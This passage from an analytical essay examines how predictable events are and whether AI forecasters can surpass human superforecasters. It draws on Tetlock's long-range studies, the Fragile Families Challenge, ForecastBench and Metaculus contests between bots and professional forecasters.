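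How much a superintelligence could gain from information is much less clear. Superforecasters had an information level of 0.60, and a superintelligence could close only some of the gap between 0.60 and 1. Part of the gap consists of signals that did not exist yet when the superforecasters made their forecasts, such as a minister's sudden resignation the following week. A superintelligence could still gain by reading articles that nobody on the team had read and drawing inferences that nobody had drawn, but the model provides no way to measure these parts of the gap separately.

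The contest itself may also have caused some of the superforecasters' remaining error. About ten days before the outcome, their forecasts became slightly more biased than those of ordinary trained teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that people competing for first place rounded small probabilities down to zero to score slightly better on most questions, accepting an occasional heavy penalty.

### How accuracy falls with time

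Superforecasters can also predict events further ahead. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues compared how well people could tell events that would happen from events that would not. Superforecasters did this as reliably 300 days in advance as ordinary forecasters did 60 days in advance. Anyone who had tested only ordinary forecasters would therefore have underestimated how well people can predict events 300 days ahead.

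Very few studies look more than a year or two ahead. Old long-range forecasts are hard to score because, as Open Philanthropy points out, many were too vague to judge, and in other cases nobody kept measuring what the forecast was about. However, Tetlock asked a small number of people some precise long-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and the last outcomes became known in 2022.

Tetlock asked which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and which countries' borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997, when the questions about borders were added. They spent about a minute on each country. The table shows the Brier scores that Tetlock and colleagues calculated. The base-rate column gives the score for always forecasting the base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

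| Question | Years ahead | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores get worse with time partly because more happens in 25 years than in five, so the base rate moves closer to 50%. Comparing people with the base-rate column is more informative. On borders, their error was about a third smaller than the base rate's after five years but only about an eighth smaller after 25, so they had lost most of their advantage. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was still half the base rate's after 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that had acquired nuclear weapons by then and 9% to the others.

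The result on nuclear weapons is impressive for a minute's thought, and it counts against the claim that all forecasting fails after a few years. But it rests on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give people a chance, and they admit that the questions were easy and the period calm. The experts who did well also gave nuclear war an average chance of 5% within ten years, while the non-experts gave it 13%. If there had been a nuclear war, the non-experts would have scored better on that question. Nobody can tell from one outcome which group estimated the risk better.

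Expertise made no difference on questions about borders, and it made little difference overall in a more recent tournament. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

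The equal scores of two very different groups of skilled people are weak evidence that they reached the limit of what was predictable, just as the close match between Stratego champions was weak evidence that they had reached the limit of skill. The two groups made some of the same mistakes. Both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. Perhaps nobody could have done better in 2022, but a forecaster who understood AI research better might well have avoided the first mistake.

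### What 160 teams could not predict

Another way to look for the limit of prediction is to give many teams the same data and see how well the best one does. The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues organized, publishing the results in 2020. They used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around the year 2000. The 160 teams received almost 13,000 variables from the years up to the child's ninth birthday and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

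The teams used methods ranging from simple regression to the most advanced machine learning of the time. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and only about 5% in each of the other four outcomes. A model with just four variables did almost as well, using the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and a measure at age 9 of the outcome itself or something close to it. The teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

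This result gives only a lower bound on how predictable children's lives are. If one team can explain 20% of the variation in grades in families it has never seen, then at least 20% is predictable from these data. The result is often taken to mean that children's lives are mostly unpredictable, but the failure of all 160 teams to explain more does not show that the rest is unpredictable.

We cannot tell from a list of failed methods alone whether a process is impossible to predict or just not yet understood. Suppose 160 teams of statisticians studied a million digits from a good encryption program. They would guess the next digit correctly about one time in ten, the same as anyone else. Their simplest models would do as well as their most complex ones, and extra variables would not help. Yet anybody who knew the program and its key could predict every digit. Children's lives are surely not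 like these digits, but the same uncertainty applies to failed attempts to predict them.

In a 2024 paper, the sociologist Ian Lundberg and colleagues investigated why the predictions had failed. They interviewed 40 of the families at length and divided the error into two parts. One part is irreducible for anyone using those data, because some events happened after the survey, and the survey missed some important facts and measured some things only roughly. The rest is learning error, which arises because the teams had to estimate complicated relationships from about 2,000 families. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that people should expect predictions of this kind to be poor even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

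That conclusion seems right for a machine that has only the survey. It would face the same problem as the investor with ten years of share prices. But a machine that can talk to the children may learn things the survey missed, such as that a neighbor helps a girl with her homework every week. A superintelligence could also reduce learning error by using what it knows about millions of other families. It still could not foresee a child's accident at age 13, and the interviews do not show how much of the error comes from such events.

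### Letting the same events happen several times

An experimenter can measure irreducible uncertainty more directly by restarting the same events from the same beginning, which nobody can do with history. Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with pop songs in their Music Lab experiment, published in 2006.

More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned some visitors to a group that saw only the songs. It assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads.

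The songs that did best among people who chose alone rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th of 48 among people who chose alone came first in one world and 40th in another, because early downloads attracted more downloads.

A forecaster who knew everything about the songs and the public, but not which visitors would arrive first, would have had to make the same forecast for all eight worlds. The differences between the worlds therefore limit how accurate any forecast made before the first visitor arrived could have been, even a superintelligence's. Somebody who watched the first few hundred downloads could have made a much better forecast, and whoever controlled the website could have influenced which songs became popular. In a later version of the experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the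 displayed rankings. For most songs the false popularity became real, although the very best songs tended to recover.

Watts also worked with Travis Martin and colleagues on a 2016 study of how widely posts spread on Twitter. They had an enormous amount of data on the posts, the people who wrote them and the success of their earlier posts, but their best model explained less than half of the variation. They took this as a sign that even unlimited data would leave predictions far from perfect. This inference has the same weakness as the one from the Fragile Families Challenge.

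Their second argument is better. Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading at random through an artificial network and calculated how accurately a forecaster who knew exactly how the simulation worked could predict the spread. Very good predictions were possible only if all posts were about equally contagious and the forecaster knew how contagious they were. Small errors in that knowledge greatly reduced accuracy. No forecaster could beat this limit in the simulation, but it applies to Twitter only as far as real posts spread in the same way, and the researchers had to choose how much of the spreading to treat as chance.

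### Reeves's case that little headroom remains

Alexander's odds of 70 to 30 that AI will far outperform the best human forecasters come from a dispute with the computer scientist Daniel Reeves. In 2010, when many economists had high hopes for prediction markets, Reeves and several colleagues at Yahoo tested how much better the markets were than simple formulas. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) covered more than 7,000 American football games, almost 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

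One formula for predicting football games estimates the home team's chance of winning as 58%, the share of games that home teams win, plus half the difference between the home and visiting teams' shares of wins in their last 16 games. It uses no other information, such as injuries or the weather. Its typical error in predicting the final margin was about 3% larger than that of the Las Vegas betting market. Predictions from a contest among football enthusiasts had an error within 1% of the market's. For films, a formula that used only the number of screens and the number of web searches for the title had an error 6% larger than that of the corresponding market.

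Football leagues keep teams evenly matched, which could leave little to predict, so Goel and colleagues looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The market's advantage over the formula was still small. They concluded that returns to information diminish steeply and that there may be severe limits to prediction.

Reeves (2026), in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, applies this lesson to machines. He thinks most things people want to forecast are about as hard to predict as next month's weather, so AI will become slightly better than the best humans and then improve little. He does not find this reassuring, because he expects AI to become vastly better than people at most other things. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. He is writing about the next couple of years, and adds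 in a footnote that "maybe all bets are off for an actual superintelligence".

His evidence has the same limitation as the Fragile Families results. If markets, polls and formulas all make similar errors, they may all be near the ceiling, or they may all lack the same information. Even in football the market may not be at the ceiling, since Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a statistical model by Cade Massey and Rufus Peabody that outperforms the Las Vegas market on an identifiable subset of games. Results also vary between subjects. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2010), in *Corporate prediction markets*, found that internal markets at Google, Ford and a third company had a mean squared error as much as 25% lower than that of the companies' experts. This gain is much larger than in football, although the comparison was with experts and not with a good formula.

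### Alexander's reply

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answers that 3% is small only in comparison with the total error. Knowing how good the two football teams are improves the prediction of the margin by 0.8 points, compared with knowing only which team is at home, and the market improves it by another 0.4. By that measure, everything else gamblers know improves the prediction half as much as knowing how good the teams are.

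Alexander makes a similar argument about films, but it is less convincing. Goel and colleagues measured errors in takings on a logarithmic scale, and he thinks 6% on such a scale sounds "pretty good". In dollars, this means the market's typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.9 and the formula's by 2.0. A forecaster who predicted the average takings for every film would typically have been wrong by a factor of almost seven, so nearly all of the improvement came from two simple facts about each film.

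Alexander mainly argues that sport is a misleading example. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams equal, because nobody would watch a sport whose results were obvious in advance, but nobody arranges wars and elections in this way. On the forecasting website Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professional forecasters score about 0.13 Brier points better than somebody who always says 50%, while in football the markets score only about 0.04 points better.

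Part of this contrast comes from the choice of baseline. Many geopolitical questions ask whether something unusual will happen, so a forecaster can do well by always saying "probably not". If a fifth of the events happen, someone who always says 20% scores 0.09 better than someone who always says 50%, even without knowing which events are more likely. In football, always giving the home team's 58% win rate gains less than 0.01, because that rate is close to 50%.

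It is fairer to compare how much forecasters improve on the base rate. In the Good Judgment data, superforecasters forecasting 30 days ahead scored about 0.08 better than the base rate. The football markets scored about 0.03 better than a constant forecast of 58%. Geopolitics therefore still seems at least twice as predictable as football, and Alexander is right that a limit found in one need not hold in the other. But this does not show that geopolitical forecasts can get any better, because the professionals on Metaculus may already have removed all the uncertainty that anyone can.

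### Three guesses at the size of the headroom

Alexander next tries to estimate how good a forecaster could become. He uses a scale on which always saying 50% scores −20, an average person 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He puts Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, at 40 to 50. He then offers three "anchors", and in each he assumes that the step from the best humans to the best possible AI will be as large as some earlier step.

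- If it is as large as the step from simple formulas to prediction markets in Goel and colleagues' study, the best AI would score 56.
- If it is as large as the step from professional forecasters to Samotsvety, it would score 65.
- If the best human forecasters are as far from the limit as the best human chess players, it would score 85.

To show what these scores mean, he imagines an event that a prediction market puts at 50% and that later happens. On average, the three AIs would have given it 54%, 56% and 62%.

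A move from 50% to 54% sounds trivial, but it understates how often and how strongly the AI would disagree with the market. Consider many questions that the market prices at 50%, half of which end in "yes". The AI doesn't know which ones they are, so it will sometimes move in the wrong direction. Suppose it gives half of the questions a probability of 50% + d and the other half 50% − d, and is perfectly calibrated. Of the events that happen, a share of 0.5 + d come from the first half and 0.5 − d from the second. The average probability it gave to the events that happened is therefore

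(0.5 + d)² + (0.5 − d)² = 0.5 + 2d².

For this to equal 0.54, d² must be 0.02, so d is about 0.14. The AI would have to give probabilities of about 64% and 36% where the market probability is 50%. Its Brier score on these questions would be 0.25 − d², or 0.23.

| Anchor | Average probability given to events that happen | Typical distance from a price of 50% | Brier score (market 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
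| Formulas to markets | 54% | 14 points | 0.23 |
| Professionals to Samotsvety | 56% | 17 points | 0.22 |
| Chess | 62% | 24 points | 0.19 |

Even the most cautious anchor implies a forecaster who rightly disagrees with the market by 14 percentage points on a typical question. Kelly's gambler, whose wire was right 64% of the time, had the same advantage. If people are this far from the ceiling, the gap is large enough to matter to a trader.

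The anchors are much too rough to show that the headroom is this large. The first two assume that the next improvement will be as large as an earlier one, which Reeves denies. Alexander says that some of the figures are back-of-the-envelope calculations that relied increasingly on AI, and that the true number could be totally different. His scale also depends on who counts as the best human. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says that the Metaculus professionals are not equivalent to its own superforecasters. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in saying this, but if it is right, the human starting point should be higher.

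The chess anchor is the weakest of the three. When programs first beat the world champion, the human could win if the program started without one pawn. Today's programs can give up the equivalent of about 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this to three, and estimates that three pawns are worth about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then supposes that the best forecasters fall short of the limit by three times the difference between Samotsvety and the professionals.

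In chess, better thinking could close the whole gap between a human and perfect play, whereas the limit on a forecaster's accuracy depends mostly on what nobody can find out. Alexander replies that he uses chess only to ask how close top humans come to perfect play, but the answer may be very different in a field where chance and missing information cause most of the errors.

The figure of 85 also depends heavily on Samotsvety's score. Alexander took 50 from the team's account of its record, which he calls something of an advertisement. One of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic. If Samotsvety scores 50, it is 15 points above the professionals, and adding three times that gap gives 95. If it scores 40, the gap is five points and the same calculation gives 55, slightly less than the most cautious of his three anchors.

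## Forecasting contests between AI systems and people

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because people are already close to the irreducible error. They applied this particularly to teams of people, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". Forecasting contests can test the prediction.

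A tie or a narrow win for AI would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. To refute it, AI would have to clearly beat a team of trained forecasters who have some software of their own. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander says he generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but has never found a decisive refutation of this claim.

### How ForecastBench compares people with machines

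ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is the only public benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, entrants forecast 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program writes by filling in templates from public statistics. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a coming 30-day period than in an average 30 days of the past year.

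The other half are "market questions", which come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. Entrants on the main leaderboard may use any software, and the organizers show them a recent market price for each market question.

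*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed the benchmark's public data and code. The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters, who forecast one set of questions once, on 21 July 2024. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts every score for question difficulty.

The market's own Brier score measures how difficult market questions are. Suppose one entrant scores 0.10 on questions where the market scored 0.12, and another scores 0.07 on easier questions where the market scored 0.05. The first entrant ranks higher despite its worse raw score, because it beat the market by 0.02 while the second trailed the market by 0.02.

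For dataset questions, which have no market price, the institute uses a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together. Suppose superforecasters beat an old AI model by 0.05 in 2024, and a new model later beats the same old one by 0.04. The superforecasters would then be 0.01 ahead of the new model, although the two never answered the same question. Each comparison in such a series adds error. Old models also get worse as their knowledge goes out of date, so the institute stops using them to estimate difficulty a year after their training data end.

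### From a clear gap to a statistical tie

In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. GPT-4, released two years before GPT-4.5, scored 0.131. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year and projected that they would tie with the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Models had already overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd over the previous year.

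The tie came a few months earlier than the central projection. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large in the same direction would appear by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for xAI's two submissions were 0.16 and 0.15, and Google DeepMind's was 0.14.

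A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good. Libratus was much better at poker than its human opponents, but a few hundred hands would usually have shown no significant difference between them. The institute says that its results are more consistent with parity than with a machine lead, that they may shift as more questions are settled, and that AI may still surpass the superforecasters.

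### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, considers the comparison unfair. Its article *Not So Fast* (July 2026) objects that the institute compares constantly improving AI systems with a single measurement of human performance from 2024. In another article, Good Judgment quotes the institute confirming that newer models and superforecasters have no questions in common.

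The institute concedes both points. It relies on the difficulty adjustment to compensate, but admits that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to be public yet. Good Judgment expects that round to have the same flaw if it is another one-off exercise.

Good Judgment also objects, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026), that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure and did not work in teams. About eight people forecast each question, whereas the company assigns at least 16 to even a minimal project and lets them update their forecasts. This objection matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was mainly about teams. Teamwork improved accuracy in Tetlock's tournament, so superforecasters working in their usual way would probably have been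 more accurate.

One reader of the forum version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought its comparison with human forecasters was unfair to the AI systems. The human score is the median of a crowd's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, while each early AI entrant was a single model. The complaint was fair in 2025 but is weaker now because Cassi's system combines several models.

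In April, Good Judgment's strongest point was that superforecasters led on market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events. Their adjusted score on these was about 0.039, compared with about 0.059 for the best machine (lower is better). But by July, Cassi's system led the superforecasters on market questions too. Good Judgment replied that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. This is true, and it limits what Cassi's lead shows about geopolitics. But Good Judgment had treated market questions as the better test when superforecasters were ahead on them.

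Good Judgment also points out that AI developers now know the templates and data sources for the dataset questions, while the superforecasters saw them for the first time. This could explain part of the AI systems' progress on those questions.

### How much of the score comes from the market price

An entrant that sees the market price can do well without any forecasting skill. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. It copied the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price.

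The institute also ran its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price. The table gives Brier scores on market questions in August 2026, converted from figures that Dominus calculated.

| Forecaster | Adjusted Brier score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0.25 |
| Institute's simple models, without the price | 0.235 |
| Institute's simple models, with the price | 0.102 |
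| Copies the price it was shown | 0.085 |
| Market price ten days later, when forecasts were due | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI | 0.055 |

The superforecasters' score is worse than the 0.039 they had in April even though their forecasts never changed. The institute calculates each score by adding the entrant's margin over the market to the market's average score on all questions. That average rose as harder questions came in, so only scores from the same date are comparable.

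Without the market price, the simple models did hardly better than someone who always says 50%, though they had no access to news either. When they were given the price, their changes to it made their forecasts less accurate than the price alone.

Dominus tested 527 entrants against the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. With so many entrants, some will beat the market by luck, so the correction sets a very high standard of evidence for any one of them.

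This supports a weaker claim than Dominus's headline that none of the 527 entrants beat the price they were handed. The test compares entrants with the price on the day forecasts were due, but the organizers had shown them a price from ten days earlier. The newer price was more accurate by about 0.008, so the test was harder than the headline suggests. An entrant with internet access could have looked up a newer price, but one that relied on the price it was given could match that price and still count as worse than the market.

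Two forecasters deserve a separate test because other people had singled them out before Dominus's analysis. The superforecasters beat the due-date price by 0.017 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.035), and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 (0.006 to 0.040). The superforecasters' result is fairly free of selection bias because they were the human benchmark from the start, but it rests on only 57 questions. Cassi's result is more open to that bias because the institute had picked out its system from hundreds of entrants for scoring so well on market questions.

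The superforecasters' raw score on the 57 questions was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so their error was about a sixth smaller. If that lead is real, forecasts can be more accurate than the market price. However, these are weak markets. Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative collect forecasts without trading. An advantage over their crowds might not carry over to a market where professionals bet large sums.

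The *Financial Times* ran a related test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market-based estimates, while superforecasters did better than both. The company gives the example of September 2025, when superforecasters were 100% sure of a rate cut and the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but this is weak evidence of skill. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was better than the market's by less than 0.01, and it would have been worse by 0.15 if there had been no cut. The bank had held only about 14 scheduled meetings in that period, too few to show whether such confidence improves scores overall.

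### The same questions at the same time

Metaculus has run a head-to-head contest, which ForecastBench has not. In its spring 2026 round, according to Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters (the "Pros") and a team of ten AI systems ("bots") answered the same 99 questions. The organizers chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so that no bot could make the team through luck on these 99. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

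On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series. The last column of the table shows the probability that each average score would imply for the bots if the Pros had given the actual outcome 70%.

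| Round | Bots' average score against the Pros | Bots' probability where Pros say 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The Pros were far ahead when Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction, but a year later the lead had almost disappeared. The 95% confidence interval for spring 2026 runs from −4.87 to 2.37, equivalent to about 67% to 72% in the last column. This is better evidence of near-equality than ForecastBench provides, because it rules out a large difference in either direction on questions of this kind. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027, but it extrapolated from single models that all used a standard prompt.

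As individuals, the Pros kept more of their lead. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer. Pooling forecasts evidently helped the bots more than the Pros, probably in part because the Pros could read one another's forecasts and so had fewer independent errors to cancel out. Pooling also has limits. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the team of the best ten.

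This comparison closely matches what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, a team of trained people against the best machines, and so far the machines have not outperformed the people. But the questions ranged from Tesla's car deliveries to the temperature in March, and all had answers within months. An average over such varied questions could hide an advantage that machines have only on elections, or that people have only on wars.

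### How much luck fifty questions leave

The Metaculus Cup is an open forecasting contest that lasts about four months. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. The Hindustan Times reports that AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the next Cup, which ended on 5 September. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026) describes an earlier, larger contest in which the best bot came ninth of 2,975 entrants.

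A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on the rankings. In Metaculus's spring contest for bots, the top ten had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9 over almost 300 questions, each with a margin of error of roughly four points. Over fifty questions, the margin would be about ten points, nearly twice the gap between first and tenth place. This estimate is rough because the Cup uses a slightly different score, but the Cup's results are consistent with it. When Alexander looked at the summer Cup partway through, only two of the humans in the spring Cup's top ten were in the top ten again, and Preseen's bot had fallen from third to 40th.

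Three AIs finishing in the top five is some evidence that the best bots are better than the typical strong human in the Cup, but how much depends on how many serious bots entered. Suppose 20 entrants had a realistic chance and all were equally skilled. Bots would take at least three of the top five places half the time if ten of the entrants were bots, but only about 7% of the time if five were.

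The Cup also gives entrants more points the longer their forecast stays close to the truth, which favors software that can check the news all day. The human entrants share a prize pool of $5,000, which is little for months of work, and they are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future (2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls the Cups "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests, although his company benefits from them. The next Cup is scheduled to end on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

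### Where the machines' accuracy comes from

Much of the AI systems' advantage comes from how much they read. The Preseen forecaster says an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system worked out election results from Amharic documents on the Ethiopian election board's website. For another, it read Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels. People are allowed to do the same research, but few would do it for one question among fifty.

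He still thinks machines generally have worse judgment than people, because they lack the feel for how things usually go that people get from living. But he now thinks judgment matters less than he once did. People often rely on it because they have no time to look up how often similar events have happened, whereas a machine can look up a base rate for nearly every step of its reasoning.

Alexander asked AI forecasting systems how likely the rate of colds in America was to halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system consulted 212 sources in five minutes and gave a probability of 7%. It charged $8, a tiny fraction of the cost of a human team. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody will know for years whether these forecasts are good, and their agreement doesn't show that they are.

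The best systems also combine several models. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from a group of models and has another model weigh their reasoning. The Hindustan Times reports that some developers have models from different companies debate the answer, that Mantic buys data ordinary models cannot access, and that Preseen is trying to score pundits on their past accuracy.

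Developers can also test a system on past events. They give it only the information available beforehand, see what it predicts, change its instructions and try again, as often as they like. A person who knows how an election ended cannot forecast it afresh. This gives machines some of the practice that seemed impossible outside games. However, it is much poorer practice than Stratego programs get, because each question has only one outcome, and that outcome may have been in the model's training data. It is also unclear how much any of these methods matters. One man in Texas won the September Cup with a bot he built in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, beating four startups with more than $15 million in funding.

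In its spring data, Metaculus compared two versions of each of eight models. Both versions had the same information, but one reasoned more before answering. That version did better in all eight pairs. With GPT-5.1, for example, it scored 11.3 points against 4.6 for the standard version. If extra reasoning made no difference, eight wins out of eight would happen only about once in 256 times, though the pairs were not fully independent because they all used the same questions. More reasoning clearly still reduces the models' errors. But these were single models that had not yet reached the Pros' level, so the extra reasoning may only have removed mistakes that good human forecasters don't make.

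### What the contests leave out

All these contests test predictions of what will happen, but decision-makers often need to know what would happen if they took a particular action. After talking to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, Alexander described on Astral Codex Ten several kinds of question on which machines are weak or untested.

Some forecasts are conditional, such as how high crime will be next year if a city hires more police. The institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI systems were still worse at these forecasts than top superforecasters, but expected them to improve gradually.

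Even a perfect conditional forecast may not help the mayor. Cities often hire police because crime is rising, so crime may well be higher in the cities that hire more, even if the new officers reduce it. The mayor wants a causal forecast of how much the hiring itself would change crime. One approach is to forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in the hiring. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team to forecast but not for a machine. At least one company does something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works.

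Because history happens only once, the institute is studying causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see what difference it made. As in the Music Lab experiment, the replays could also reveal the limit on how accurate forecasts can be. If a city falls in 30% of the replays, the ideal forecast is 30%. Comparing people's and machines' forecasts with that figure would directly show how much each could improve, at least in the game.

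Alexander writes that top human and machine forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. Forecasters on Metaculus gave only a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, which a bot then won. Some experts think the repeated underestimates are one large error, because progress on different AI tasks is correlated. Others think forecasters rely too much on historical base rates in a field that is changing quickly. In either case, people and machines have been making the same mistake, so a tie between them would not reveal it.

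AI systems' long-range forecasts are almost untested because capable AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough. A forecaster at Mantic told the Hindustan Times that people are still better at forecasting over periods of years. Good Judgment says that AI systems are also poor at writing forecasting questions. In its trials, their questions relied on data that didn't exist and missed the political context that would have made them useful. An AI system could therefore match people in every contest and still be a worse adviser to someone who doesn't yet know what to ask.

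### What a tie shows about the ceiling

AI and the best humans are about equal for a period, whether AI then levels off near them or goes far past them. In chess that period came in 1996 and 1997, when Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue and then lost to it. Chess programs have become far stronger since.

Whether machines slow down as they reach the human level is more informative. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the bots gained about 19 points on the Pros. At that pace, they would have gained roughly another eight by the summer and taken a clear lead, but they gained only one. Wilson's p-value for that change (0.784) implies a margin of error of about seven points, so a gain of eight is only just consistent with the data. This slightly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it comes from a single season, and progress could also have paused because no substantially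 better models came out in time.

Disagreements between people and machines also give some information about the ceiling. If two forecasters with the same information were both at the ceiling, they would both give the conditional probability and so agree on every question. If they instead have equal Brier scores but typically differ by d, the average of their forecasts scores better than either one by d²/4.

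The width of the confidence interval in the spring contest implies that the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome typically differed by a factor of about 1.2, such as 50% and 60%. Averaging two forecasts 10 percentage points apart would improve the Brier score by 0.0025. The improvement on yes-or-no questions may be smaller, because the interval also reflects numeric questions. Some of the disagreement may come from things that only one team had read, so each team could be using what it knew well and still gain from the other's forecasts.

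An improvement of 0.0025 is tiny by the standards of these contests, though larger than the 0.0016 that made Kelly's gambler rich. It is also only a minimum for how much forecasts could improve, because averaging removes errors that the two teams make separately but not mistakes they share or clues they both miss. If most of the remaining room for improvement lies in those shared errors, a better forecaster would have to disagree with both people and today's machines, and a tie between the two cannot show how often that forecaster would be right.

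## Evidence from business strategy, leadership and persuasion

Forecasting contests mostly use questions whose answers will be known within months. A company's strategy may take ten years to succeed or fail, and even then people may disagree about how much the strategy contributed to the result. Barak and Edelman think superior intelligence helps least with decisions of this kind. They expect AI to outperform people as engineers but to have little or no advantage as chief executives.

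### Why intelligence might help engineers more than executives

Barak and Edelman sort goals by how soon somebody can judge the result. An engineer can test a bridge design for strength and cost before construction, so designing a bridge is a short-term goal. Maximizing a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal because nobody can confidently judge a plan for it until the company has carried it out.

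A supermarket chain's sales forecasts illustrate their argument. Next week's sales depend on things like the weather and holidays, and a cleverer analyst will make better use of that information. Next year's sales also depend on rivals, wages and fashions, so every forecast gets worse, but a clever analyst may still do much better than an average one. Sales in 15 years depend on the choices of so many people that, as in a chaotic system, analyzing the details no longer helps. The best forecast then comes from a rule of thumb that an ordinary manager can apply as well as a superintelligence can, such as assuming that sales will grow as fast as the local population.

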